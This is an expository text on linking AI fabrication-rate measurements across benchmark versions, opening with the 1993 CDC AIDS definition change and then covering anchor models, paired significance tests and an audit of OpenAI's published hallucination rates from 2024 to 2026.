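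CDC therefore estimated when the patients with only a low CD4 count would develop an opportunistic illness. Data from an earlier project suggested a median of 19 months. CDC added these expected illnesses to the observed ones and corrected for late reports to get the figures in the last row. The method depends on the earlier patients being similar to the new ones. It also counts some people who died before developing an opportunistic illness and misses illnesses that clinics did not report. CDC calculated that correcting for both would raise the estimates by only 2% to 3%.

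A more serious problem is that CDC had too little data to make the same adjustment for the three added conditions, so it counted patients with those conditions directly. They made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 one. Without them, the totals would be about 57,600 and 57,000, a fall of 1%. Some of these patients would eventually have met the old definition, so the true change probably lies between a slight fall and the published rise of 3%. CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, a report on the following year, repeats the 3% as a figure based on "consistent definitions", which overstates its certainty.

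The new definition also distorted the counts for more than one year. Health departments had a backlog of people who had met its criteria before 1993, and 56% of the cases reported that year had been diagnosed earlier. First-quarter reports were 178% higher than a year earlier, but fourth-quarter reports were only 67% higher. CDC later gave totals of 106,618 for 1993 and 80,691 for 1994. Even though both years used the new definition, the 24% fall between them is misleading, because much of the backlog had cleared.

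No single ratio could have converted counts between the two definitions in every state. Nationally, 2.2 cases were reported in 1993 for every one that met the old definition. The new criteria accounted for 35% of cases in North Carolina, giving a ratio of 1.5, and 71% in Colorado, giving a ratio of 3.4. Local differences in HIV testing and in the spread of tuberculosis probably explain some of this variation.

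CDC did not change the AIDS case definition for children under 13 in 1993. Reported cases in this group rose 24%, from 783 to 968, so the epidemic appears to have been growing among children at least. But most of these children had acquired HIV from their mothers, and their numbers followed the rise in AIDS among women more closely than the trend among men, who made up most adult cases. Cases counted under an unchanged definition are good evidence of the trend in their own group, but they show the overall trend only if the two would have moved together without the change.

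## Linking results across a benchmark change and testing for a regression

Suppose a developer measures fabrication as the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, and publishes a rate of 20% for one model on the old version of a benchmark. The next model has a rate of 26% on the new version. The six-point increase could come from the new model, the new questions or both. A tester who has prepared for the benchmark change can separate the two effects with fairly little work.

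### Before the benchmark changes

The tester should record the case definition, the question set, the denominator and the other parts of the rate in a versioned document. Each change should get a new version number and a dated entry that gives the reason.

Two rates from the same named question set may not be comparable, because the grader can change. According to Artificial Analysis's public version log, AA-Omniscience v1 had three graders within a year. Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first half of 2026, after the older model was deprecated, and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it in August. A "v1" rate recorded in November 2025 and one from September 2026 therefore come from different graders.

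Splitting the questions into a fixed core and a rotating set also helps. In a test of 2,000 questions, the tester might keep 1,000 private and unchanged for several releases and replace the other 1,000 every year. The core allows direct comparisons with older models, and the rotating set keeps the test current and helps reveal leaks. If a new model's rate falls from 20% to 14% on the core but stays at 20% on fresh questions of similar difficulty, the core has probably leaked into its training data.

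The tester should store every response, with the date, the settings and the model identifier that the provider returned, so that the responses can be rescored if the scoring rule changes. In his study of invented package names, Churilov corrected his rule for what counts as invented and rescored the stored responses of all five models. The new rates were between 0.76 and 0.82 times the old ones, with an average of 0.80. Without the stored responses, he might have multiplied every old rate by such an average, which would have changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 5.41% to 4.33%, when the correct figure was 4.09%. That error of 0.24 percentage points is about half of the difference between the rates of Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5. Five of Churilov's responses were missing, however, and he could not exactly reproduce his earlier rates.

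### Running anchor models on both versions

An anchor model is an unchanged model that the tester runs on both versions of the benchmark, so any consistent change in its fabrication rate comes from the benchmark. Dividing its rate on the new version by its rate on the old one gives a comparability ratio, as in the bridge studies of death certificates. In the example, the new version drops 600 easy questions from the original 2,600, and the tester runs three anchors.

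| Anchor | Wrong on old version | Wrong on the 600 dropped questions | Wrong on new version | Ratio | Successor's 26%, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 260 (10%) | 0 | 260 (13%) | 1.30 | 20.0% |
| Middling | 780 (30%) | 60 | 720 (36%) | 1.20 | 21.7% |
| Weak | 1,300 (50%) | 200 | 1,100 (55%) | 1.10 | 23.6% |

The successor's 26% on the new version therefore corresponds to between 20.0% and 23.6% on the old one. Its predecessor had a rate of 20% on the old version, so the anchors are compatible with anything from no regression to a rise of 3.6 points, or almost a fifth. They rule out the six-point rise that a direct comparison of the two rates would suggest.

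The ratios differ because the dropped questions were easier for some models than for others. The strong anchor got all 600 right, so all of its errors remain in the new version and are divided by fewer questions. The weak anchor made 200 of its errors on the dropped questions, and those errors are no longer counted. A tester should therefore choose anchors that cover the range of strengths and give most weight to those closest in strength to the model in question. Even then, two models with the same overall rate may have made different numbers of errors on the questions that were easy for most models.

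The effect of changing the questions also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. If the tester drops 20 questions that the model got right, the model's all-question rate rises from 30% to 37.5% and its net score (correct minus incorrect answers, per 100 questions) falls from 30 to 12.5. Its missed-question rate stays at 75% because the denominator excludes correct answers. This stability is an advantage of the missed-question rate, which is otherwise hard to interpret.

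Rerunning the predecessor on the new version is much better than converting through anchors. In the example, the predecessor gets 480 of the new version's 2,000 questions wrong, or 24%. Four of the six points therefore came from the benchmark change, which leaves a comparison of 24% against 26% on the same questions. Because this version only drops questions, rescoring the predecessor's stored answers would give the same information, but a rerun would be necessary if the tester had added questions.

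### Ratios by topic and a fixed mix

A new version often changes the mix of topics too, and a single overall ratio then combines the effect of the new mix with the effect of the other changes. Here is one anchor's result on a test with two topics.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Law: share of questions | 50% | 25% |
| Law: fabrication rate | 10% | 12% |
| Software: share of questions | 50% | 75% |
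| Software: fabrication rate | 30% | 33% |
| Overall rate | 20% | 27.75% |
| Overall rate, standardized to the old mix | 20% | 22.5% |

The overall ratio is 1.39, but it is only 1.20 for law and 1.10 for software. Most of the increase comes from asking more software questions. Weighting the topic ratios as in the old version, the way epidemiologists adjust for age, lowers the overall ratio to 1.13.

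Narrow topics make poor strata because each contains few questions. The current AA-Omniscience set has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 71 per topic. A rate of 20% on 71 questions has a margin of error of 9 points, so a ratio of two such rates is very imprecise. The benchmark's six broad domains, with an average of 500 questions each, would give a margin of about 3.5 points at the same rate.

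In a published trend, the tester should end the old series at the benchmark change, start a new one, and give both values for every model that ran on both versions. A chart should not join the two series with a line. If the tester also publishes converted rates for older models, each rate needs a label and a range, such as "20.0% to 23.6%, converted".

### Testing the difference on paired questions

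The predecessor got 480 of the 2,000 questions wrong and the successor 520. The usual test for two percentages treats these as results from two separate samples. The difference is 2 points, and its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × 2/2,000) = 1.37 points

where 0.25 is the average of the two rates. Dividing 2 by 1.37 gives a z score of about 1.5. If the models were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time, so the test finds no clear regression.

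But the samples are not separate, because both models answered the same questions. The full results are these:

| | Successor wrong | Successor not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor wrong | 370 | 110 | 480 |
| Predecessor not wrong | 150 | 1,370 | 1,520 |
| Total | 520 | 1,480 | 2,000 |

On 1,740 questions the models had the same outcome, and these questions cannot favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the 260 questions on which exactly one model was wrong. If the models were equally reliable, each of these would be as likely to go against one as against the other, like 260 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

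z = (150 − 110) / √(150 + 110) = 40 / 16.1 ≈ 2.5

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1.3% of the time. The same answers now give fairly strong evidence of a regression.

The paired test is more sensitive because many questions are hard for both models, and pairing removes the variation this causes. If their errors were unrelated, the models would have differed on about 750 questions instead of 260, and McNemar's formula would give 40/√750, or 1.5, the same as the unpaired test. The 95% interval for the rise is 0.4 to 3.6 points with pairing and −0.7 to 4.7 without.

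A paired test requires each model's results on individual questions, but most developers publish only overall percentages. Churilov compared his five models with an unpaired test, although all of them had answered the same prompts. For the share of responses with an invented package, a paired test on his stored data would probably have distinguished the models more clearly.

### Repeated runs

Because a model's answers vary between runs, some of the 260 questions that separated the models would not do so in another run. To measure this, the tester runs each model several times, calculates how often it is wrong on each question, and compares the models' error rates question by question.

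Running each model more than once reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose two runs of the same model disagree on 4% of questions. Running each model five times instead of once would then shrink the margin of error in the example from 1.6 points to 1.4. Even a hundred runs would leave it at 1.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 2,000 questions the tester happened to choose. Once each model has had a few runs, it is better to spend the money on more questions.

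Repeated runs are more valuable when the question set is small and the models are supposed to be identical. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares copies of the same model hosted by different companies. It raised the number of runs of its long-document test from 10 to 25, and the average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. The extra runs alone would be expected to reduce it to about 3.0. The update also corrected two answer keys and changed the grader, which may explain the rest of the drop.

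### Errors that come in clusters

The tests above assume that each question provides separate evidence. This is doubtful if several questions come from the same document, because a model that has confused two court cases may get all of the questions about them wrong. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent that turns the factual statements in a source text into questions, so AA-Omniscience could have groups of questions from the same source.

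The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With ten questions per document and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The z score in the example then falls from 2.5 to 1.8, and the regression is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can treat each document as a unit, by resampling whole documents instead of single questions.

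Repeated fabrications also leave a study with less independent evidence than the number of mentions suggests. In Churilov's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names.

### Many comparisons

A tester who examines many topics is likely to find false regressions. With 42 topics and a 5% significance level, an unchanged model would show about two significant changes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 88% if the topics were independent.

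Churilov compared ten pairs of models and used the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for the number of comparisons. The method sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by ten, the next by nine and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Seven of the ten pairs stayed below that threshold. The seventh was Haiku and Sonnet, with a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.012 after multiplying by four.

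The regression in the main example has a p-value of 0.013. If that were the smallest of five p-values, the correction would raise it to 0.065, and the regression would no longer be statistically significant. The tester should therefore choose one main comparison before seeing the results, usually the overall rate against the direct predecessor, and treat results for individual topics as leads for further testing.

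### The smallest rise worth acting on

A statistically significant rise in the fabrication rate can be too small to matter, and a test may find no rise because it had too few questions. The tester should decide in advance how large a rise would justify delaying a release or warning users. If a model answers a million factual questions a day, a rise of one percentage point means 10,000 more false answers each day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each false answer does and how many more correct answers the new model gives.

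The choice determines how many questions the test needs. The table shows the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. The figures are based on rates near 25% and models whose results differ on 13% of questions, as in the example.

| Smallest rise to detect | Questions, paired test | Questions per model, unpaired test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10,200 | 29,400 |
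| 2 points | 2,550 | 7,400 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 410 | 1,200 |

The paired figures come from the approximation n = 7.85 × d / δ², where n is the number of questions needed, d is the share of questions on which the two models' results differ, and δ is the rise. Halving the rise quadruples the number of questions needed. Even with pairing, 2,000 questions were slightly too few to detect a 2-point rise reliably, so the tester in the example was a little lucky to find it.

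If the developer had decided to act on rises of 1 point or more, the interval of 0.4 to 3.6 points would not show whether to act, because the regression, though probably real, may be smaller than that threshold. About 5,000 questions would narrow the margin of error to 1 point, and if the estimate stayed at 2, nearly the whole interval would lie above the threshold. If the interval had been −0.5 to 0.8, the developer could have concluded with some confidence that any regression was below the threshold, which a non-significant result alone does not justify.

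### AA-Omniscience, from v1 to v1.1

Artificial Analysis replaced the AA-Omniscience questions in October 2026 and published a comparison linking the old and new versions. The new set has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published at the original launch and those it considered saturated, meaning too easy to separate models. It also revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. The grader had not changed since August, so differences between the versions should mainly reflect the change in questions.

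Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models' net scores were 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median fall of 0.6 points. The company describes the scores as "mostly aligned" but does not report how many models it compared or how their ranks changed. Its comparison of public and private questions, which covered 86 models, is a separate check. Ranks could easily change near the top, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were at most a point apart on v1.

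The median fall was 0.6 points and the mean was 2. At least half of the models' scores therefore fell by 0.6 points or less, or rose, and the other half must have fallen by at least 3.4 points on average. Subtracting 2 from every old score would be wrong for most models, and the announcement does not describe which kinds of model had the largest falls.

On the results page, Artificial Analysis explains that the lower scores reflect "the dataset change, not model regression". This must be true for an unchanged model run on both versions of the benchmark, apart from chance and any change in how a provider serves the model. The explanation does not apply when a new release on v1.1 is compared with its predecessor on v1, because the difference could include a real regression.

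Removing saturated questions does not fully explain the lower scores. The revision must have removed at least 2,400 questions besides the 600 public ones. If a model with Claude Fable 5.1's v1 results had answered all 2,400 correctly, its net score on the remaining 3,000 would have been about −2, down from 43. Most models' scores barely changed, so the added and corrected questions must have offset much of this effect, or many of the removed questions were not easy for every strong model.

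The bridge has a more basic limitation for fabrications because the published averages cover only the net score. A fall of 2 points could mean two more false answers per 100 questions, two fewer correct ones, or one of each, so readers cannot derive a conversion for the hallucination rate from these averages. A ratio would not work for the net score either, because the score can be zero or negative.

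Halving the number of questions also made the results less precise. For a model with 60% correct and 20% false answers, the margin of error in the net score due to the choice of questions rises from 2.0 points to 2.9. This matters less when two models answer the same questions, but a one-point lead on v1.1 is still weak evidence of a real difference.

According to the announcement, a new public subset of questions was recalibrated so that its accuracy and hallucination rates match those of the private questions. The close match between public and private scores at launch is therefore partly by design. This makes the match weaker evidence that earlier publication had not inflated scores, but a useful baseline for detecting future leaks.

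### Item response theory

Educational testers have long had to compare students who sat different versions of an exam. Their main tool, item response theory, estimates an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, the probability that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For example, a strong model with an ability of 2 and a weak one with an ability of 0 might take a test that is half easy questions (difficulty −2) and half hard ones (difficulty 1).

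| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test | Change if the easy half goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 98% | 73% | 86% | −13 points |
| Weak model | 88% | 27% | 58% | −31 points |

Removing the easy half widens the gap between the models from 28 points to 46, though their abilities are still 2 and 0. When Artificial Analysis moved its overall Intelligence Index to harder tests in October, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20. The index also changed its mix of subjects, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

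To link two versions of a benchmark, the tester keeps some questions in both and assumes their difficulty has not changed. Results on these common questions put the old and new models on the same scale. The tester then uses that scale to work out the difficulty of the new questions. The method uses results from every model, including models that ran on only one version.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, combining many of them into one scale for comparing models over time. Such a scale needs fixed points, which are presumably Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, since Epoch AI's table of scores gives no interval for either. The 90% interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores just below GPT-5, but 39 points wide for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak 2023 model. The link is less reliable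 for models that are far from the fixed points or have few results in common with the others.

A common scale also depends on the quality of the links. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a response model to 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that an estimate of how much fabrication rose is correct.

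The simple item response model is also a poor fit for fabrication rates because it has only two outcomes, right and not right, so it treats a false answer and an abstention the same. An AI model that learned to decline instead of guessing would get no credit. The tester could define the outcomes as "wrong" and "not wrong", but then an AI model that declined every question would look ideal. A sounder version estimates both knowledge and willingness to answer, which takes more data. For two releases of one AI model, the paired test is simpler and relies on fewer assumptions. Item response linking is most useful for a long series of AI models when no single question set covers them all.

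### Freezing a benchmark or replacing it

Freezing a benchmark keeps the measure the same, provided that the grader and settings don't change either. Researchers can then run a paired test between a new release and any older model with stored answers. This is why Churilov reused the original study's prompts.

His study also shows the risk of reusing old prompts. These had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data. Churilov acknowledges that he did not check his results with new prompts. His conclusion that models have barely improved probably still holds, because contamination would make the newer models look better than they are. A finding of large improvement on the same prompts would be much harder to defend.

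Saturation is another reason to replace questions, because a nearly perfect score leaves too few errors to detect a regression. Suppose the old model gets 6 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new model gets 10 wrong. Only the old model misses 4 of these questions, and only the new model misses 8. The error rate has risen by two thirds, but McNemar's test gives a z score of only 1.2, which is not statistically significant.

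Wrong answer keys also account for a larger share of the measured errors as models improve, but the tester can correct the key and rescore all the stored answers without needing new questions.

Replacing a benchmark in small steps is usually better than never changing it or replacing it all at once. If the tester keeps a fixed core of questions, successive versions always share some questions, and the tester can retire part of the core on a schedule once its replacement has run alongside it. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience so that its question set could be updated continually. In October, Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability on one continuous scale, while it changes the tests in its Intelligence Index to keep distinguishing the best models. Separating these purposes is sensible because the best test for ranking current models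 is rarely the best one for measuring a trend over three years.

Replacing the whole benchmark makes sense when most of the core has leaked or the best models get almost everything right. The tester should then run the anchors and the predecessors of the models people currently use before closing the old version.

### Withdrawn models and models that change under the same name

If the developer has withdrawn the predecessor, nobody can run it on new questions. A paired test can still compare its stored answers with the successor's on the questions that both versions of the benchmark share, and this is better than any conversion of scores between versions.

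If the predecessor's answers weren't stored, a third model tested on both versions of the benchmark may link the results. Suppose the withdrawn predecessor's rate was 2 points below model M's on the old version, and the successor's rate is 1 point above M's on the new one. This suggests that the successor is about 3 points worse than the predecessor. But the uncertainties combine, so two differences with a margin of 1.6 points each give a total with a margin of about 2.2. The total is also only approximate because the two differences come from different questions.

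Models with downloadable weights make the safest anchors because the tester can keep a copy. Artificial Analysis chose such a model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, to play the customer in one of its tests, partly so that the same version would remain available. However, a tester who uses only open-weight anchors may have none as strong as the best commercial models, and the ratios in the example show why that matters.

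Even if a predecessor's weights have been kept, its results can change when someone else runs it. Hosting companies may compress a model to save money, limit the length of its answers or introduce bugs. Of 103 hosted copies that Artificial Analysis tested in November 2026, 24 scored significantly below the copy it ran itself. Chance would explain only a few of these. Rerunning the predecessor through a worse host would raise its fabrication rate and could hide a regression in its successor.

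Developers also update models without changing their names. Churilov requested DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", a general name that nominally stood for V3.2, but the provider's responses included an identifier for V4 Flash. He could not tell whether the model had changed during his run or shortly afterwards, so his table may list the DeepSeek rate under the wrong model.

Epoch AI avoids some of this confusion by listing dated versions separately. On its index, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3 and the June version scores 130. That difference is about what the best models gain in four months, though the October version's interval includes the June score. The index measures general capability, but a fabrication rate could also change between versions with the same name.

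A tester should request a dated version wherever the provider offers one. For models without dated versions, a small monthly check will catch most changes. Each month, the tester asks the model the same 200 core questions and counts how many outcomes differ from the month before. If 8 outcomes normally change between runs and 30 change in one month, something has changed in the model, its settings or its hosting, even if the overall rate is the same. The tester then records later results as a new entry in the series, with its own name and date, and can no longer use the model as an anchor.

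## Checking one developer's published rates, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published fabrication rates, or claims about them, for all eight releases in the table below, which are listed by date. It has changed the questions, the unit and the browsing setting so often that readers can compare only a few neighbouring rows.

| Release | Question set | Browsing | Unit | Denominator | Grader | Compared with | Comparable with the row above? |
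|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | SimpleQA, PersonQA | Off | False answers | Probably all questions | Not stated | o3 | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | SimpleQA, PersonQA | Off | False answers | Probably all questions | Not stated | o1 | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | SimpleQA, PersonQA | On | False answers | Probably all questions | Not stated | o3 with browsing | Only with o3's new figures |
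| GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | On | False claims; responses with a major error | All claims; all responses | Model with web access | o3 | No |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking (November 2025) | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | On and off | False claims; responses with a major error | All claims; all responses | Model with web access | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Only with GPT-5's December figures |
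| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | On and off | False claims; responses with a major error | All claims; all responses | Model with web access | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | High-stakes prompts; conversations flagged by users | Unspecified in the claim | False claims | Unspecified in the claim | Unspecified in the claim | GPT-5.3 Instant | No |
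| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Conversations flagged by users | Not stated | Responses with any error; responses repeating the flagged error | All responses | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol | No |

The o1 figures come from the o3 card and the GPT-5.1 figures from the GPT-5.2 card. For GPT-5, the table lists only the main test.

No test ran through the whole period, so readers cannot follow any single rate from o1 to Astra. On PersonQA, o3 had fabricated more than o1, and the factuality section of the GPT-5 card four months later does not include that test. The same section of the GPT-5.2 card does not include SimpleQA. By the Astra card, OpenAI had replaced typical prompts with flagged conversations. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each change. For example, o3's PersonQA rate with browsing on was only 2.4%, which left little room for improvement.

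The test on flagged conversations may stay in use longer. It has its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two cheaper models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. To compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, a reader should look for results from both models on the same conversations, in the same card.

OpenAI's early SimpleQA rates are probably shares of all questions, judging by what it published later. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI defined the hallucination rate by the question "did the model answer the question incorrectly". Its later breakdown for gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that the SimpleQA rates in the GPT-5 card are shares of all questions.

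### Four comparisons of GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking and o3 in several ways and published the results in one system card. The biography rates below come from two charts in that card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Test | Rate | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, browsing off | Questions answered falsely | 46% | 40% | 13% |
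| Typical ChatGPT prompts, browsing on | False claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| FActScore biographies, browsing on | False claims | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| FActScore biographies, browsing off | False claims | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |

Each row is a fair comparison of the two models on one task. OpenAI could correctly have announced a reduction of 13% or 85%. The 65% figure is the most relevant to ordinary ChatGPT users, but a company that runs the model without search and asks it for isolated facts should expect a reduction closer to 13%.

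One of the charts also shows that gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, had a higher rate of false claims than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on biographies without browsing (6.9% compared with 5.6%). On typical prompts with browsing, gpt-5-main had the lower rate. The card's text does not mention the regression on biographies, and OpenAI discusses only the reasoning models in the text about that test.

### Linking GPT-5 to o1

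SimpleQA is the only test in the table that connects o1 to GPT-5, but its reported rates for the same model differ between cards. The o3 card reports a hallucination rate of 51% for o3, while the GPT-5 card reports 46%. The rate for o4-mini, a smaller model, also fell, from 79% to 75%. With about four thousand questions, chance would rarely move a rate by more than two points.

For both models, accuracy rose by as much as the hallucination rate fell. A corrected answer key would have this effect, because some answers previously marked wrong would be marked right. In July, between the two cards, OpenAI wrote that it was considering updating the test after finding possible flaws in the grading. Updates to the models could also be the cause, because both the o3 and GPT-5 cards give figures for the latest versions of older models.

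The card's own comparison shows GPT-5 Thinking improving on o3 by 6 points, but a reader who ignored the restatement would compare GPT-5 Thinking's 40% with o3's original 51% and find an improvement of 11 points.

The same problem affects the comparison with o1. In the o3 card, o1's rate was 44%, 7 points below o3's. In the other card, GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 40%, 6 points below o3's. Using o3 as the common reference, GPT-5 Thinking is about 1 point worse than o1, or roughly equal after allowing for rounding and chance, although comparing the two rates directly would suggest a 4-point improvement. By the same method, its accuracy is about 3 points higher than o1's. OpenAI's reasoning models therefore seem to have made little progress on fabrication between o1 and GPT-5 on short questions answered from memory, though they improved a great deal on longer answers.

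### GPT-5 Thinking's restated rates

At launch, GPT-5 Thinking had a claim-level rate of 4.5% and a response-level rate of 4.8%, according to the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's August 2025 card. Four months later, OpenAI published charts comparing the model with GPT-5.2. According to values reported by the website Aigazine, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate was now 1.1%, about a quarter of the August figure, while its response-level rate had risen by about half, to 7.3%.

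The December values are second-hand, but they are consistent with what OpenAI wrote. Aigazine reported that 8.8% of GPT-5.1's responses and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's had a major error, a fall of 34%. OpenAI's launch announcement reported a 30% fall in responses with errors. Aigazine also gave a claim-level rate of 0.8% for GPT-5.2, which is consistent with the card's statement that the rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas with browsing.

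The last column below divides the response-level rate by the claim-level rate.

| Card | Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 1.7 |
| August | GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| December | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 6.6 |
| December | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 5.9 |
| December | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 7.3 |

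The August card's other two models, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, had ratios of 1.6 and 1.2. All the December ratios are several times higher, so the measure probably changed. An update to GPT-5 Thinking could have changed its rates, but would not explain the same pattern in the two newer models.

In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, so 100 responses contained about 34 false claims, but only 4.8 of those responses had a major error. If the December responses also had 7.5 claims each, 100 of them would have contained about 8 false claims. For 7.3 of those responses to have a major error, nearly every false claim would have to be major and in a different response.

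That could happen if the grader had stopped recording minor errors. In August, OpenAI defined the claim-level rate as covering "minor or major errors", while the December card refers only to claims with "a factual error". The other main possibility is that the grader found many more claims in each response, because the answers were longer or because it divided them into smaller claims. If the relation between false claims and major errors had stayed as it was in August, the December responses would have needed about 47 claims each.

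Dropping minor errors or splitting the text more finely would explain the lower claim-level rate, but neither would raise the share of responses with a major error. Longer answers, harder prompts or a lower threshold for calling an error major would raise that share. OpenAI probably changed at least two things, but the card does not describe any change.

The next table shows what happens if a reader compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with the wrong figures.

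| Compared with | Change in false claims | Change in responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August card | −82% | +21% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December card | −27% | −21% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December card | −47% | −34% |

The first row mixes figures from two cards and shows either a huge improvement or a clear regression, depending on the unit. The second row is the fair comparison with GPT-5. OpenAI's launch announcement compared GPT-5.2 with its direct predecessor, GPT-5.1, which is a natural choice but also gives the larger improvement. In the card, OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors, which is more cautious than the 30% in the announcement.

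GPT-5 Thinking could serve as an anchor model between the two cards, with comparability ratios of 0.24 for false claims and 1.5 for responses with a major error. These ratios are not reliable enough to convert o3's rates, because they come from a single model that OpenAI may have updated in between. OpenAI could have linked the cards much better by regrading GPT-5 Thinking's stored August responses with the December grader and publishing both results.

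### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without browsing

The December card also has results without browsing. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing the news site Mashable, gives them as 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. Aigazine's much lower figures are presumably the results with browsing.

| Model | Browsing on | Browsing off | Reduction from browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.3% | 16.8% | 57% |
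| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | 12.7% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% | 10.9% | 47% |

The table lists the figures without browsing as shares of responses, which they are more likely to be than shares of claims. If they were shares of claims, browsing would have cut GPT-5 Thinking's rate from 16.8% to 1.1%, a factor of about 15. In the August tests on long answers, browsing cut the same model's claim-level rate by a factor of less than four.

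Whether GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 did better depends on browsing. With browsing, GPT-5.1 gave about 21% more responses with a major error than GPT-5, and without browsing it gave 24% fewer. The order also reverses between the two settings when errors are measured as a share of claims. GPT-5.1 was therefore worse than GPT-5 for people who used it with search, but better for developers who ran it without. OpenAI published results for both settings, so each group could find the relevant comparison, which the August card had not made possible for these prompts. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in both settings.

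Another result in the December card, from the missing-image test, is harder to use because it doesn't include GPT-5. GPT-5.1 failed about 34% of the time, while the August card reported 9% for GPT-5 Thinking on a similar test. But in August OpenAI counted responses that a grader classified as deceptive, and in December it described the test as measuring whether the model attempted an answer. A model that guessed and warned the user about the missing image might pass the first test and fail the second. GPT-5.1 may be worse than GPT-5 Thinking, but the nearly fourfold difference between the two cards isn't enough to establish that.

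### The Astra card's two metrics

For the user-flagged conversations, the Astra card reports both how many responses contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. This is useful because a model can avoid a known error and make a different one. Suppose an older model makes an error in 75 of 100 conversations and repeats the flagged error in 60, while a newer model makes an error in 50 and repeats the flagged one in 20. Repeated errors have fallen by 67%, but responses with any error have fallen by only 33%, so the first figure alone would exaggerate the improvement.

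The card's text describes Astra's errors as "substantially fewer" than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement appears only in a chart. OpenAI calls the first metric "the response-level hallucination rate", but the response-level rate in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards counted only major errors. The new rate would therefore be higher for the same responses, even without the change to harder conversations.

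OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The warning is in the section on harmful requests, where someone looking up the hallucination results could easily miss it. The same reasons apply equally to factuality, so OpenAI should repeat the warning there.

Like the earlier cards, the Astra card may use updated versions of older models for comparison. This helps customers choose between the models available today, but it makes progress over time harder to measure. For example, if a model launched with a fabrication rate of 10%, an update lowered it to 8%, and its successor has a rate of 6%, the reduction is 25% from the updated version but 40% from the original. Publishing the version's date next to each figure would let readers tell which version was used.

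### Corrections after publication

OpenAI's recent cards have dated change logs, which help readers track a rate. On September 22, 2026, the company revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. On the card, Astra now scores 64.7 on the professional version of the test, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch page lists 63.4 for Astra, presumably the uncorrected score. If so, the correction increased Astra's lead from 2.9 points to 4.2. The log does not list the old values, so readers need another source to work out the size of the correction.

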